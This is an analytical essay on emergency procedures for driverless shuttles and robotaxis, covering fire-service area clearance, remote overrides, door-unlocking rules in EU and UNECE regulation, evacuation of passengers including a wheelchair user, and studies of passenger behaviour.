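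Officials can also clear a whole area by sending the manufacturer a message that identifies the area, for example by address, junction or coordinates. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. A shuttle at 20 km/h covers 667 metres in that time, so it could enter the area before the order reaches it. Once a fire department gives notice that it wants to send such messages, the manufacturer has 30 business days to supply the necessary information.

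Official descriptions of this duty differ in how much they require. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that vehicles inside the area must leave and no others may enter. The adopted text, however, requires the manufacturer to direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area, and it is easier to prove that the manufacturer did this than that every vehicle left. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition of the area to match the statute after companies and others commented that the draft went further.

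"Leave or avoid" is also a poor instruction for some shuttles. If the only approved route runs through the area, a shuttle may have to drive past the fire to get out. A shuttle with smoke in the cabin should not leave while people are climbing out. The remote operator must be able to exempt an individual shuttle and tell the officials why it is staying.

California exempts heavy commercial vehicles from the voice device and override rules, but not passenger transport vehicles as state law defines them. This affects shuttles because the new regulations let public bodies and universities operate driverless transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds (about 6.4 tonnes), and many shuttles would fit within that limit. According to Inside Global Tech, the regulations also require a visible sign that the ADS is engaged, though federal vehicle standards might override this design requirement. The sign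 would help firefighters working in front of an electric vehicle, which may be silent even when the ADS is engaged.

### Moving a shuttle that has no steering wheel

The officer in Austin solved the problem by climbing into the driver's seat. Waymo's staff sometimes rely on police to do this. The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* describes a recorded emergency call from California in which a remote assistant wanted officers to drive away a car that could not turn round after the highway patrol had turned back traffic. A typical shuttle has no driver's seat, and companies are starting to build robotaxis without one. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted its first exemption for a driverless passenger vehicle without manual driving controls to Zoox, an Amazon company, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

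California requires manufacturers to give police and firefighters access to any override system that lets a person on the spot move the vehicle, and to train them to use it. This rule helps little with instructions from outside the vehicle, because officials depend on the remote operator if the vehicle has no such system.

EU law partly solves this problem by allowing short-range remote control after a minimal risk manoeuvre. Even at walking pace, a shuttle driven this way would clear 20 metres of road in 12 seconds. The EU rule does not specify who holds the control. California guarantees access for officials but does not require a control. A transport operator could combine the two approaches by keeping a handheld control in a locked box on the outside of the shuttle and giving the fire service the key.

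Neither rule helps if the vehicle has lost power. A parking brake that locks mechanically keeps the shuttle from rolling, but it also keeps a fire crew from pushing it. The same locked box should therefore contain a mechanical brake release, with a warning to chock the wheels first on a slope. Anyone who obtained the key could misuse the contents, so opening the box should alert the control centre.

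### Two cars at a green light

In May 2026, a woman posted a video of herself stuck behind two stationary Waymo cars at a traffic light, with a caption asking whom she could yell at. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* reports that she waited through ten green lights before calling 911, with a line of cars behind her, and that the blockage lasted 50 minutes.

The evidence for the duration is weak. The woman describes her channel's content as skits, hyperfixations and rants, and the figures are only loosely consistent. Ten green lights in 50 minutes would be one every five minutes, which is very slow. With a more usual cycle of two minutes, she would have called after about 20 minutes, and the other 30 would have passed after the call.

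Drivers behind a stalled bus can ask its driver whether to wait or turn round, but drivers behind a stalled shuttle have nobody to ask, and even 20 minutes is a long time to be in that position. They have to decide whether a blocked junction justifies an emergency call, and if they make one, the police then have to call the company. A telephone number painted on the back of the vehicle would spare the police most of these calls. The control centre could also detect the problem itself, since a vehicle that stays still through two green lights with a clear road ahead almost certainly needs help.

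### Passengers who do not wake up

Robotaxi companies also summon emergency crews to passengers who turn out to be asleep. Austin's emergency services call these cases "sleepers" and recorded 99 in Waymo's first nine months in the city. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, told TTNews that only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials put San Francisco's total at 250 in 2025. The companies publish no figures, so outsiders can't calculate how often this happens per ride.

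A check on a passenger usually starts when the trip has ended and the passenger has not got out. A remote assistant speaks through the loudspeakers and looks at the cabin cameras. If the passenger does not respond, company rules often require the assistant to call 911. The dispatcher needs to know whether the passenger is breathing, and if the assistant can't tell, Austin treats the call as a possible heart attack. An ambulance or fire crew then drives to the car, opens the door and usually finds the passenger asleep and wakes them.

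This procedure can be too slow for a sick passenger, and it can also send an ambulance unnecessarily when a passenger is only asleep. In the Los Angeles case, firefighters opened the sleeping man's door nearly an hour after his trip had ended, according to TTNews. The assistant had tried repeatedly to wake him, but it is unknown how much of the hour was spent waiting, calling out to him and getting the crew there. Someone whose heart had stopped would have died in that time. The sleeping man said the response made him more likely to use Waymo.

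By the reasoning applied earlier to stop requests, the assistants are right to call, since a 3% chance of a real emergency is well above the illustrative threshold of about 1%. But the city pays for the ambulance that the company decides to call. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argued that this removes much of the companies' incentive to find a better solution. For instance, they could send their own field staff to passengers who are clearly breathing and call ambulances only for the rest.

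The assistant needs a better way to check for breathing. A resting adult takes a breath every three to five seconds, so 15 seconds of steady, well-lit video of the chest should show at least three. The assistant should turn on the cabin lights, zoom in, and call an ambulance at once if it sees no movement. A thick coat can hide normal breathing. The gasps that sometimes follow a cardiac arrest can look like breathing, so the assistant should also treat irregular movement as an emergency.

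On a shuttle, another passenger can touch the sleeper's shoulder or check for breathing, but late at night there may be no other passenger. The end of a trip is a less useful time to check on passengers, because a shuttle on a loop keeps going and usually has no record of each person's intended stop. Staff could check anyone who stays on for a full lap, but at 20 km/h a lap of the 4.8-kilometre Cheonggye route takes at least 14 minutes, and a passenger who collapses just after boarding would wait that long for help. Sensors might shorten the wait. When a woman gave birth in a Waymo car in San Francisco in December 2025, the car detected "unusual activity" and an assistant called her during the ride.

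### What bystanders should be able to do

The bystanders in Austin reached the car before the officer did, but could only shout at it. An outside help point, a button with a microphone and loudspeaker, would have let them start the call to the control centre about half a minute sooner. California's voice device could serve this purpose. Land Line describes it as an interior and exterior system for nearby first responders, and bystanders could use the same loudspeaker. The control centre should put bystanders' calls behind those from passengers and officials unless the caller reports a danger to life.

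An outside stop button is harder to justify. It is almost useless on a moving shuttle, because the shuttle passes a pedestrian at 5.6 metres a second. The button would mainly keep a stationary shuttle from setting off, for example when a child has crawled underneath or a strap has caught in the door. A person can already do this by standing in front of the shuttle, but then they can't reach the child or the strap.

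For the same reason, the button would help an attacker. Someone trying to reach a passenger would otherwise need a second person to block the shuttle while he stood at its door. With a stop button beside the door, he could stop the shuttle himself. The danger is greatest at night, when a passenger may be alone on board.

The best compromise is probably a button at a front corner, too far from the doors for the person pressing it to reach them, that keeps the shuttle stopped only while it is pressed. It would also open a voice call to the remote operator and show them that side of the vehicle. An operator who sees a child under the shuttle can immobilise it, which frees the bystander to help. If the operator sees an attacker, they can call the police and let the shuttle drive off as soon as the attacker releases the button. If nobody answers the call, a lone rescuer has to release the button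 to reach the child, and sensors under the floor would then be the child's only protection.

Passengers should hear an announcement inside the vehicle when somebody outside is holding it. The outside loudspeaker must not reveal how many people are on board or that a passenger is alone. The outside button should not affect the doors, since rescue crews need a separate door release with its own safeguards.

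Companies can also immobilize a vehicle remotely, with similar results for the people inside. Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police because two 15-year-old riders were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it, according to *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026). Disabling a shuttle would also detain passengers who were not involved. The remote operator should normally stop the shuttle where those passengers can get out, and tell the police how many of them there are.

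### What rescue crews need to know at once

Police and fire crews can misjudge a shuttle's situation from outside. For example, an officer who sees a shuttle stopped in a busy lane may try to have it moved, unaware that a wheelchair user is halfway down the ramp. Crews therefore need information about the shuttle and its passengers before they act.

| Fact | What depends on it | How to find out | In the smoke case |
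|---|---|---|---|
| How many people are on board, and who can't walk | Whether to search the cabin, and how many ambulances to send | Cabin cameras and the passengers themselves | Eight, including a wheelchair user and a child travelling alone |
| The state of the traction battery | Whether it may be burning, and whether enough charge is left to drive | Temperature and charge readings from the vehicle | Normal readings would point to a bag or the street; rising temperatures would mean that everyone must move well away |
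| Whether the shuttle can move, and whether it might | Whether to clear the road or work beside the vehicle | The ADS and the remote operator | It should be immobilised before anyone leaves |

A shuttle's charge level matters even when there is no fire. According to Silicon Canals, Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 after idling in gridlock around the fireworks. An officer who learns that a shuttle has ten minutes of charge left can let it out of the jam first.

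The remote operator can give all three facts in about ten seconds, starting with confirmation that the shuttle is immobilised. A small outside display should show the same information to crews who open its cover, in case the connection fails. The display should run on the separate battery that powers the hazard lamps.

The number of people on board is the hardest detail to keep correct. Tapped cards record who got on but may not record who got off, and smoke can hide a child on the floor from the camera. Once people start to leave, the count is out of date within seconds. The operator should give the count with a time, such as "eight on board at 14:02, five seen leaving since", so the crew knows to look for three more.

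## Opening the doors and getting out

After the shuttle stops, the eight people inside still have to escape the smoke through a locked door, possibly without electric power, and step into a street they can barely see. On a bus, the driver would check the mirror and press a switch to open the doors. On a driverless shuttle, the manufacturer has to decide in advance when the doors unlock, who may open them, and how they open if the electronics have failed.

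### From standstill to an open door

The vehicle first confirms that it is stationary and applies the parking brake. Designers must choose a speed below which the emergency door controls work. UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to Regulation No. 107* (2015), a paper for the UN commission that manages international vehicle rules, suggested disabling the controls inside buses above 3 km/h instead of 5 km/h, because of reports from bus operators. A shuttle moving to a better stopping place at 6 km/h exceeds both limits, so passengers could not open the doors until it stopped again.

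The shuttle then checks whether anyone getting out would step into traffic. If it takes two seconds to step down and get clear, a cyclist at 20 km/h covers 11 metres in that time and a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres. The sensors have to detect traffic at least that far back on the door side.

If the way is clear, the doors unlock. In most emergencies the shuttle should only unlock them and leave a passenger or the remote operator to open them, because passengers are likely to treat a door that swings open by itself as an instruction to get out. If there is a fire under the floor, the shuttle should open the doors itself, because everyone has to leave.

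If the power fails, a mechanical release has to disconnect the door from its motor so that someone can push it open. The doors on the Continental prototype stay closed when they fail, which protects passengers while the shuttle is moving but makes the release essential once it has stopped.

### The European door clauses

The European Commission's regulation requires that any remote operator be able to open the powered doors. It also requires that, in an emergency, automatically operated doors unlock by themselves once it is "safe to do so" and passengers have a way out of a stationary vehicle, through either the doors or an emergency exit.

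Automatic unlocking depends on a safety judgement, while passengers' ability to get out depends only on the shuttle being stationary. These conditions can conflict if a shuttle stops in its lane with smoke inside and cars passing the door. The automated driving system (ADS) may keep the door locked while a passenger wants to leave. The most sensible reading is that the safety condition restricts only the ADS, so a passenger can still open the door by hand once the shuttle has stopped.

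Manufacturers could reasonably object that one frightened passenger might open the door and lead seven others into the road. A short delay would reduce this danger. If the sensors detect an approaching car, the first pull on the handle could trigger a spoken warning and open the door three seconds later. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in that time. A second pull would open the door at once.

Allowing an emergency exit as an alternative to unlocked doors would let a manufacturer keep the doors locked and provide only a window that passengers can push out or break, which would be useless to a wheelchair user. To protect everyone on board, passengers must always be able to open the door with the ramp.

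Opening the doors remotely helps when passengers are unconscious or can't find the handle. The regulation doesn't require that the operator be able to relock them, and there is a good case for not adding this ability. An operator looking at a smoky camera image can advise passengers to stay inside but should not be able to keep them there.

### Bus rules written for a driver

UNECE's *Regulation No 107* (2015), the international rule on bus construction, assumes a driver even in its definitions. A "service door" is one that passengers use in normal circumstances "with the driver seated". An automatically operated door opens only after the driver has enabled it and a passenger has pressed a button, except when someone uses the emergency controls. The driver's consent is therefore required only for ordinary opening, which resolves the conflict in the EU clauses.

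UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement 2 to the 10 series of amendments* (2026) adapts the rule to vehicles without a driver or manual controls. It changes the definitions of passengers, crew members and automatically operated doors, along with provisions on door operation, emergency systems and accessibility. S&P Global reports that amendments to about 90 existing UN regulations, probably including this one, accompanied the new rules on automated driving. If the ADS takes over the driver's role of enabling the doors, the emergency controls must still work even if the ADS has not enabled the doors.

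Other changes to the bus rule also strongly affect driverless vehicles, though they were not specific to them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2020 proposal covered fire alarms triggered by temperature, the opening of all powered doors for an evacuation, and safety information cards. Opening every door suits a bus with doors only on the kerb side, but on a shuttle with doors on both sides it would let some passengers out into traffic.

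In 2026, all 33 treaty members present also voted to adopt UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 10 series of amendments* (2026), which clarifies what manufacturers must tell people about where emergency exits and fire extinguishers are and how to use them safely. Passengers need this information more when no driver is there to point to the exit.

Perhaps none of these bus rules applies to the shuttle in the smoke case. Regulation 107 covers only minibuses and larger buses, and Seidl and colleagues explain that a vehicle with nine seats or fewer counts as a car under the British categories, which derive from EU law. A vehicle that can't exceed 25 km/h falls outside both the car and bus categories. Since the European Commission's regulation uses the same categories, its door clauses probably don't cover the slowest shuttles either. The national authority that permits the service has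 to write the exit requirements for those shuttles.

### Doors that open without power

A separate UN group, led by Germany with South Korea as vice-chair, is working on doors that people can open after a power failure. UNECE's *UN R11* (2026), the group's draft of 3 September, would amend the rule on door latches to require handles and releases that are unobstructed and intuitive to use from inside and outside. Technicians would test them with the main power supply disconnected. A system that fully locks the vehicle could activate only when the vehicle's master switch is off.

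Power-assisted doors would have to keep working for 60 minutes after a power loss. Manufacturers could achieve this with a mechanical release, backup power or a fail-safe design, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A mechanical release is the best choice for a shuttle because it has no time limit. A backup battery that lasted only an hour would be empty if a passenger waited 90 minutes for help before trying to leave.

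The latch rule may become more useful for small shuttles than the bus rule. A parallel proposal would extend the latch rule to vehicles without a driver or manual controls and add requirements for their door locks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UNECE's *Emergency Door Opening* sets out a second stage of work on rescuing people after a crash, so those requirements will take longer.

Attackers as well as rescuers can use an outside handle that works without power. The Star reported that firefighters in Los Angeles opened a robotaxi to check on a sleeping rider; he could not have let them in. A shuttle could keep its outside handles locked in normal service and release them after a power failure, a collision, or a stop request that nobody at the control centre answers. An attacker could exploit these situations too, but they are rare, and keeping the handles locked would leave unconscious passengers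 shut inside.

### Passengers who stayed and a passenger who fled

Accounts of the robotaxi failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 differ on whether passengers could open the doors. The curiosities website that reported waits of up to 90 minutes also wrote that some couldn't. A traffic police officer said in a video that the doors could be opened, but that some passengers hesitated because of heavy traffic and called the police (The Express Tribune, 2026). DZRH News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) carries an official statement that passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers were stranded for hours.

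The police are the better source on whether the doors worked, although they may not have known about every car. If they are right, the doors worked, but passengers were afraid to get out where the cars had stopped. The company offered little guidance. An Apollo Go customer service representative told City News Service that staff could look into a problem only with a vehicle number, and claimed to know nothing of a wider failure (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Baidu had not issued a statement by then. OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) reports that police and company staff went out to help.

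On 7 January 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, drove onto light-rail tracks and stopped as a train approached, and the passenger got out. The car then continued along the tracks near another train, without a collision or injury, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Entered Phoenix Light-Rail Tracks, Prompting Passenger to Exit*. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026) describes a resident's video in which trains approach from both directions and the car reverses down the tracks seconds after the passenger leaves.

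A door that unlocks only when nothing is approaching could have trapped this passenger, since the approaching train was the reason to get out. The check has to distinguish a car that will pass beside the vehicle from a train that will hit it. Until it can do that reliably, passengers need a door release that works without the check.

The car's next movement created another danger. Regulation 107 describes a device that keeps a bus from driving off while a door is not fully closed, but the device doesn't protect anyone once the passenger has shut the door. After an emergency exit, a shuttle should stay where it is until a remote operator releases it. If it has to move off rail tracks immediately, it should first check for people nearby and sound its horn. In San Diego on 16 November 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi reportedly stopped on trolley tracks and then backed through a lowered crossing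 gate (AI Incident Database's *Light-rail systems*). Anyone who had got out and was standing behind that gate would have been in its path.

### When to stay and when to leave

Whoever can best compare the danger inside the shuttle with the danger outside should decide whether passengers leave. In the fastest emergencies, there is no time to ask that person.

| Danger | Risk of staying | Risk of leaving | Who should decide |
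|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke in the cabin | Breathing becomes harder within seconds | Stepping out on the wrong side | Each passenger; the remote operator advises on the side |
| Battery fire | Flames or toxic gas can cut off the door | Fire close to the vehicle | The vehicle or the operator orders everyone out |
| Rising water | Water pressure can hold the door shut | A current can sweep people away | The operator while the floor is dry; passengers once water comes in |
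| Attacker inside | The victim is shut in with him | He may follow the victim into an empty street | The victim |
| Passing traffic, nothing wrong inside | Another vehicle may hit the shuttle from behind | A car may hit someone on foot | The operator advises; passengers may still leave |
| Shuttle stuck on rails | A train hits the shuttle | A train comes on the next track | Passengers, without waiting for advice |
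| Attacker outside | He may break in | He can reach the passengers | Passengers; nobody opens the doors remotely unless they ask |

In rising water, passengers have less time to open the doors than they might expect, because the force on a door that has to move outwards grows with the square of the depth. If the door is 80 centimetres wide and the cabin is still dry, water 30 centimetres above the sill presses on it with about 350 newtons, roughly the weight of 36 kilograms. At 60 centimetres, the force is about 1,400 newtons, and most people couldn't open the door. The door opening group has discussed requiring electric windows beside the front seats to work for two minutes after a vehicle enters water, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would not help in a shuttle whose windows don't open.

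Traffic is most dangerous to people who move slowly. Suppose 600 cars an hour use the lane beside the shuttle, arriving at random, with an average of one every six seconds. If someone crosses the lane in three seconds without looking, there is a 39% chance that a car arrives in that time. If they take six seconds, the chance is 63%. Many drivers would brake, but this risk is why passengers should leave on the kerb side and why a shuttle should not unlock the other side automatically.

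### Getting eight people out of the smoke

If the shuttle has reached the kerb, only the door facing the pavement should unlock. The remote operator tells the passengers which way to go and where to gather, upwind and well away from the vehicle. Before the door opens, the operator also picks two adults to help the wheelchair user and a third to stay with the child, because without clear tasks all seven may walk away.

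The ramp has to work without electricity. Regulation 107 defines a portable ramp as one that a driver or crew member can deploy, and a driverless shuttle has neither. A simple option would be a plate hinged at the doorway that a passenger can unfold by pulling a strap. If the shuttle has a motorised ramp instead, passengers must be able to push it back by hand, because a ramp that jams halfway out can block the door for everyone.

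International law doesn't require small shuttles to have a ramp. Regulation 107 requires wheelchair access only on city buses that carry more than 22 passengers and have room to stand, and lets national authorities decide for smaller vehicles. UNECE's *UN R107* (2025), an amendment to improve accessibility, also covers only those larger buses.

A wheelchair ramp is much easier to use when it lands on a kerb. If the shuttle's floor is 30 centimetres above the road and the ramp is 1.2 metres long, helpers have to hold back a quarter of the combined weight of the wheelchair and its user. If the two weigh 100 kilograms together, that feels like 25 kilograms. A kerb 15 centimetres high halves the load. A heavy electric wheelchair can double the load, and its user may do better to drive down without help if the chair still works.

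The order in which people leave affects how long each of them breathes smoke. If seven people walk out 1.5 seconds apart, the doorway is clear after about ten seconds. Unfolding the ramp and rolling down it might take another 20. If the helpers unfold the ramp first, the wheelchair user can be out after 20 seconds, but the others have to wait. Letting the people who can walk go first gets most passengers out sooner and lets the helpers work from outside, but it is fair to the wheelchair user only if the helpers stay.

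If the shuttle has stopped in its lane beside parked cars, there may not be enough room to use the ramp. The ramp takes up 1.2 metres and the wheelchair needs about 1.5 metres more to turn, but the gap to the parked cars may be only a metre wide. In thick smoke there is no time to move the shuttle, so the helpers have to lift the wheelchair user out and leave the chair behind. They should ask the user how to lift them, since a bad grip can injure both the user and the helper.

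## What passengers can and will do in an emergency

For everyone to get out of the smoke, the door has to work, someone has to press a button, someone has to unfold the ramp, and two adults have to stay to help the wheelchair user. It is hard to test whether ordinary passengers would do this, because researchers can't expose them to a real shuttle fire. The available evidence comes from virtual reality studies, trial rides with staff on board, and older psychology experiments.

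### Six emergencies in a virtual taxi

The most detailed study is *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services (APS) to perform* (2025), from Britain's Department for Transport. The research agency Lacuna and Loughborough University put 91 people from the English Midlands into a virtual self-driving taxi. Ten were children aged 8 to 17, who took part with their parents. Recruiters sought people with characteristics protected by British equality law, such as disability, age, pregnancy and religion. Only 40 participants reported no disability. The department wants to use the results to help decide how much support operators of driverless services must provide.

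The researchers built six scenes: a stranger tries to open the taxi's door at a red light, a fellow passenger falls ill, the taxi drives past the rider's destination, floodwater and a barrier block the road, the taxi catches fire while its doors stay shut, and another car hits the taxi from behind. Each participant saw three of the six, and about 45 people saw each scene. Some rode alone and others in groups of four. Each scene lasted 10 to 15 seconds and ran more than once while a moderator asked what the participants would do and whether they could do it by themselves.

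Of the 83 people who filled in a closing questionnaire, 82% agreed that they had a sense of "being there", and one felt hot during the fire. But they sat on chairs and described what they would do, so nobody had to find a real handle while their eyes stung. The researchers also made the flames cartoonish to avoid distressing anyone. The study is therefore better evidence of what people think they would need than of how they would behave.

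### Fire, illness and a missed stop

In the fire scene, riders had to notice the fire, work out whether it was spreading, stop the taxi and find a way out. The doors were jammed, so they would have to leave through a window. A woman who was six months pregnant said she wouldn't want to jump out even if she could break the glass. A woman with a physical impairment asked whether the ramp would still fold out after the electrics failed. These answers are a good argument against the European clause that accepts an emergency exit in place of unlocked doors.

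The Department for Transport suggests scoring the glass in advance so that people with little strength can break it. It also suggests possibly adding a removable roof panel, but hardly anyone who can't climb through a window could climb through a roof. The department also recommends fans that switch on automatically to clear smoke. Passengers shouldn't wait inside for the fans to work, because fresh air can feed a fire.

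In the medical scene, an unfamiliar passenger lay on the floor and said they didn't feel well. Some participants wanted to stop the taxi and leave before finding out how ill the person was, because they didn't want to get involved or didn't want the person to be sick on them. Others would have stayed to help but had reservations. Younger people felt inexperienced, and some women suspected a trick to draw them closer. One man wanted video proof that he had done nothing wrong to a female passenger. As a Black man, he said, he didn't know how another passenger might react to him approaching them.

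A remote operator can easily remove some of these worries by telling everyone that the camera is on and asking a particular passenger to help. The helper then has a witness and a reason to approach.

Some participants would have redirected the taxi to a hospital. On a shuttle, this is usually slower than waiting for an ambulance. A shuttle travelling at 20 km/h takes nine minutes to cover three kilometres, while an ambulance averaging 40 km/h takes four and a half and brings treatment with it. The decision should in any case stay with the remote operator, since it affects everyone on board.

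In the mildest scene, the taxi drove past its stop at the library, and riders wondered why and how far it would take them. Some let it continue, in part because they didn't know how to stop it. Others wanted to get out at once, and in the study's task analysis they press an emergency stop button or give a voice command. On a shuttle, this would make the vehicle brake with everyone aboard and occupy a remote operator for a need rather than an emergency. Announcing the missed stop and where the shuttle will halt next would prevent many of these presses. On the Cheonggye route, most people could walk back from the next stop in about seven minutes, but steps might block a wheelchair user.

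### The passenger's six tasks

The researchers used all six scenes to derive a framework of tasks that pass from the driver to the passenger. The right-hand column shows the framework applied to the smoke case.

| Stage | What the passenger has to do | In the smoke-filled shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Notice that something is wrong | Smell the smoke, or see others react to it |
| Assessment | Judge how serious it is | Tell a burning battery from somebody's vape |
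| Decision | Choose whether to stay, stop or leave | Weigh the smoke against the traffic outside |
| Use of controls | Stop the vehicle and release the door | Reach the button, possibly from a wheelchair |
| Communication | Inform the control centre, the emergency services and people nearby | Say where the smoke is coming from and who needs help |
| Aftermath | Get medical care and onward transport, and report what happened | Find somebody to collect the child |

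The framework works better as a checklist than as a sequence. It places the controls after assessment and decision, but a passenger who suspects a fire should press the stop button before assessing the situation, because a needless stop does little harm on a slow shuttle. The participants who wanted to leave before looking at the sick passenger also skipped the assessment stage.

The last stage is easy to neglect. If helpers have carried the wheelchair user out and left the chair in the smoke, that person is sitting on the pavement with no way to move. The control centre has to send a replacement chair as well as an accessible vehicle, and should do so before the fire crew arrives.

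### Needs of different passengers

The Department for Transport analysed the discussions by personal characteristic. The numbers in the first column overlap because one person could belong to several groups.

| Group and number of participants | What made an emergency harder | What participants or researchers proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impairment (10) | Getting out quickly; a ramp or door that fails with the power | Doors that unlock automatically, a clear path, a reliable ramp |
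| Visual impairment (5) | Not seeing who is outside or where the hazard is | Spoken descriptions, textured buttons, an enlarged camera picture |
| Hearing impairment (11) | Missing alarms; not following an operator's voice | Flashing lights, text, subtitles on the intercom |
| Autism (7) and ADHD (10) | Too much noise and information at once | Short, calm instructions in order, and a person to talk to |
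| Children aged 8 to 17 (10) | No adult to take charge | A live operator and step-by-step guidance |
| Aged 66 or over (10) | Frailty and reduced mobility | Wide doors, low steps, manual releases |
| Pregnant, or had a child in the past year (9) | Difficulty climbing; protecting a baby | Automatic doors, low thresholds, a prompt medical check |
| Women (48) | Fear of a stranger or an aggressive driver | An exit on the side away from the threat, an emergency button |
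| Never use the internet or a smartphone (4) | Unfamiliar screens | Physical buttons, an intercom, a window to open or knock on |

Across all groups, the most common need was clear information about what was happening, followed by a safe way out, guidance on dealing with people outside, and reassurance. This order depends on the choice of scenes, only one of which involved a fire. It does not show that information matters more than an exit when the cabin is filling with smoke.

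The groups were small, and the people in them were probably more capable than many shuttle passengers. Everyone except the children had to be able to use public transport independently, and the researchers excluded people with dementia, epilepsy or a traumatic experience in a taxi. Participants also tended to speak for others. For example, young people imagined the needs of old people. The published list of moderators' introductions pairs three of them with the wrong scenes. This is presumably a misprint, but if the moderators read them out that way, it would have confused participants about what they were seeing.

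Another limit is that the taxi seated only four and the group sessions represented the riders as friends or family, so no participant had to decide whether to help a larger group of strangers escape a bus fire.

### Trial rides on real vehicles

Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, came closer to testing a shuttle without staff by introducing the safety steward as someone taking notes. They gave 119 people rides in an EasyMile EZ10 on an office campus in Berlin, at no more than 13 km/h. On a scale from 1 to 6, riders rated their worry about their own safety at 1.68 on average and their worry about people outside the shuttle at 2.57.

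The researchers had told riders that they could press the emergency button, and on 28 of the 62 rides somebody pressed it to see what would happen. This is weak evidence of how often people would press it without permission, but it suggests that passengers don't know what the button does and would like to find out. A transport operator could put a demonstration button at a stop or let people try the real one at an open day. Several riders said having the button made them feel safer.

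The button for calling the control room did not work, so the study did not test whether anyone would answer a call. Riders disliked the idea of a full cabin. One said twelve people would be too many, because "you can get scared and then if the door does not open".

Adeel, Gangoiti and colleagues (2024), in *Passenger Experiences Onboard the Mi-Link Autonomous Bus Services*, surveyed passengers on a 15-seat automated minibus that linked a business park with Didcot station, England, in 2023. Of 115 respondents, 88% agreed that they felt safe because there was a human operator on board, and the same share said they felt safe at low speed. The statement about the operator combines a feeling with a reason for it, so we can't tell from the answers how many would have felt safe without the operator.

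The interviews are more revealing, though there were only twelve. One passenger said that if he had never ridden this bus, he wouldn't have been too bothered by one with no driver. After seeing the operator take over for what he reckoned was 60% of the journey, he would now be slightly more nervous. A trial meant to build confidence can reduce it if staff often have to intervene.

Older and disabled passengers need the attendant for more than reassurance. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a shuttle in Detroit that connected two housing communities with a medical centre and carried about 1,500 passengers in 13 weeks. These passengers considered the operator essential. The ramp was too long for some locations, and people struggled with the hooks that hold a wheelchair in place, especially those behind it. In the smoke case,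 the wheelchair user could be fastened to the floor and unable to reach the release. This is a more serious problem than a slow ramp, and testing only the door would not reveal it.

A standing passenger on the same shuttle suffered minor injuries in an emergency stop despite gripping a support ring. The trial can't show whether passengers would help one another, because pandemic rules allowed only one passenger at a time beside the operator.

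Developers seem to have thought little about what passengers would do in an emergency. For *Situational awareness in autonomous shuttle buses* (2025), Kalda, Koskinen and colleagues interviewed mainly Estonian and Finnish developers, who generally assumed that shuttle passengers are like passengers on an ordinary bus. After a month-long pilot near Tallinn, they also surveyed 165 residents, only 28.7% of whom had ever ridden in an automated vehicle. One resident saw no reason to feel unsafe, saying of help after a malfunction or accident that "surely the manufacturers have thought it well through", but the developers' answers do not support that confidence.

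Situational awareness has three levels: perceiving something, understanding it and predicting what comes next. A passenger in the smoke case smells burning, understands that it is coming from under the floor and predicts that the flames may soon block the door. 64.8% of the residents chose a live map when asked what they needed to feel safe, and 36.5% chose constant contact with an operator. A map helps passengers tell the fire service where they are, but it doesn't help them understand the smoke.

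### Eight strangers and one door

In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it within six minutes. Eight groups of three students were also tested, and somebody reported the smoke in only three of those groups, or 38%. If each student in a group had acted as they would have alone, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

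Two mechanisms can produce this result. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which each passenger leaves it to someone else to act. In the other, each passenger sees the others sitting calmly and concludes that nothing is wrong, while the others do the same. The second is especially dangerous when there is a faint smell of burning, because bus passengers habitually appear unconcerned.

Experiments in stopped or failing shuttles are rare. *Suppose your bus broke down and nobody came* (Mirnig, Gärtner and colleagues, 2020) reports two field studies of how to manage incidents on driverless public transport. Mayas and colleagues cite it on the need for remote assistance, as well as for the short, specific instructions mentioned earlier. Aasvik, Hagenzieker and Ulleberg, who interviewed people on the street in Oslo, call for more research on the psychology of sharing a small shuttle with strangers.

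An early announcement counters both uncertainty about the danger and the tendency to wait for someone else to act. When they hear "There is smoke in the cabin," all eight passengers know the danger is real without having to read one another's faces. Assigning responsibility is harder, because "somebody please unfold the ramp" leaves it with everyone. With large seat numbers on the wall, the operator could ask the person in seat 4, but would still have to describe standing passengers by their appearance.

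Groups can also fail in the opposite way, when one passenger's action endangers the others. In the British study, a man with ADHD said that other people might be safer staying in the vehicle while he might have to get out. He was imagining a taxi, but if he opened the door of a shuttle, it couldn't move to a better place, and others might follow him into the road without knowing why he had left. If each of eight passengers independently has a 10% chance of rushing out, the chance that at least one will is 57%.

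People's decisions in an emergency depend partly on what others do. On the train at Clapham Common, about 100 passengers evacuated themselves, and those who saw others breaking windows had good reason to think the danger was serious. Shuttle passengers may well be slow to act while the danger is unclear, then rush out once somebody moves. Nobody seems to have tested this on a shuttle.

If a passenger decides to leave, the operator should keep the shuttle immobilised and tell the others at once whether to follow, for example, "One passenger has got out. Everyone else, please stay seated because there is traffic on the right." The operator should not try to hold back the person leaving, who may be right to go.

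### Controls that everyone can use

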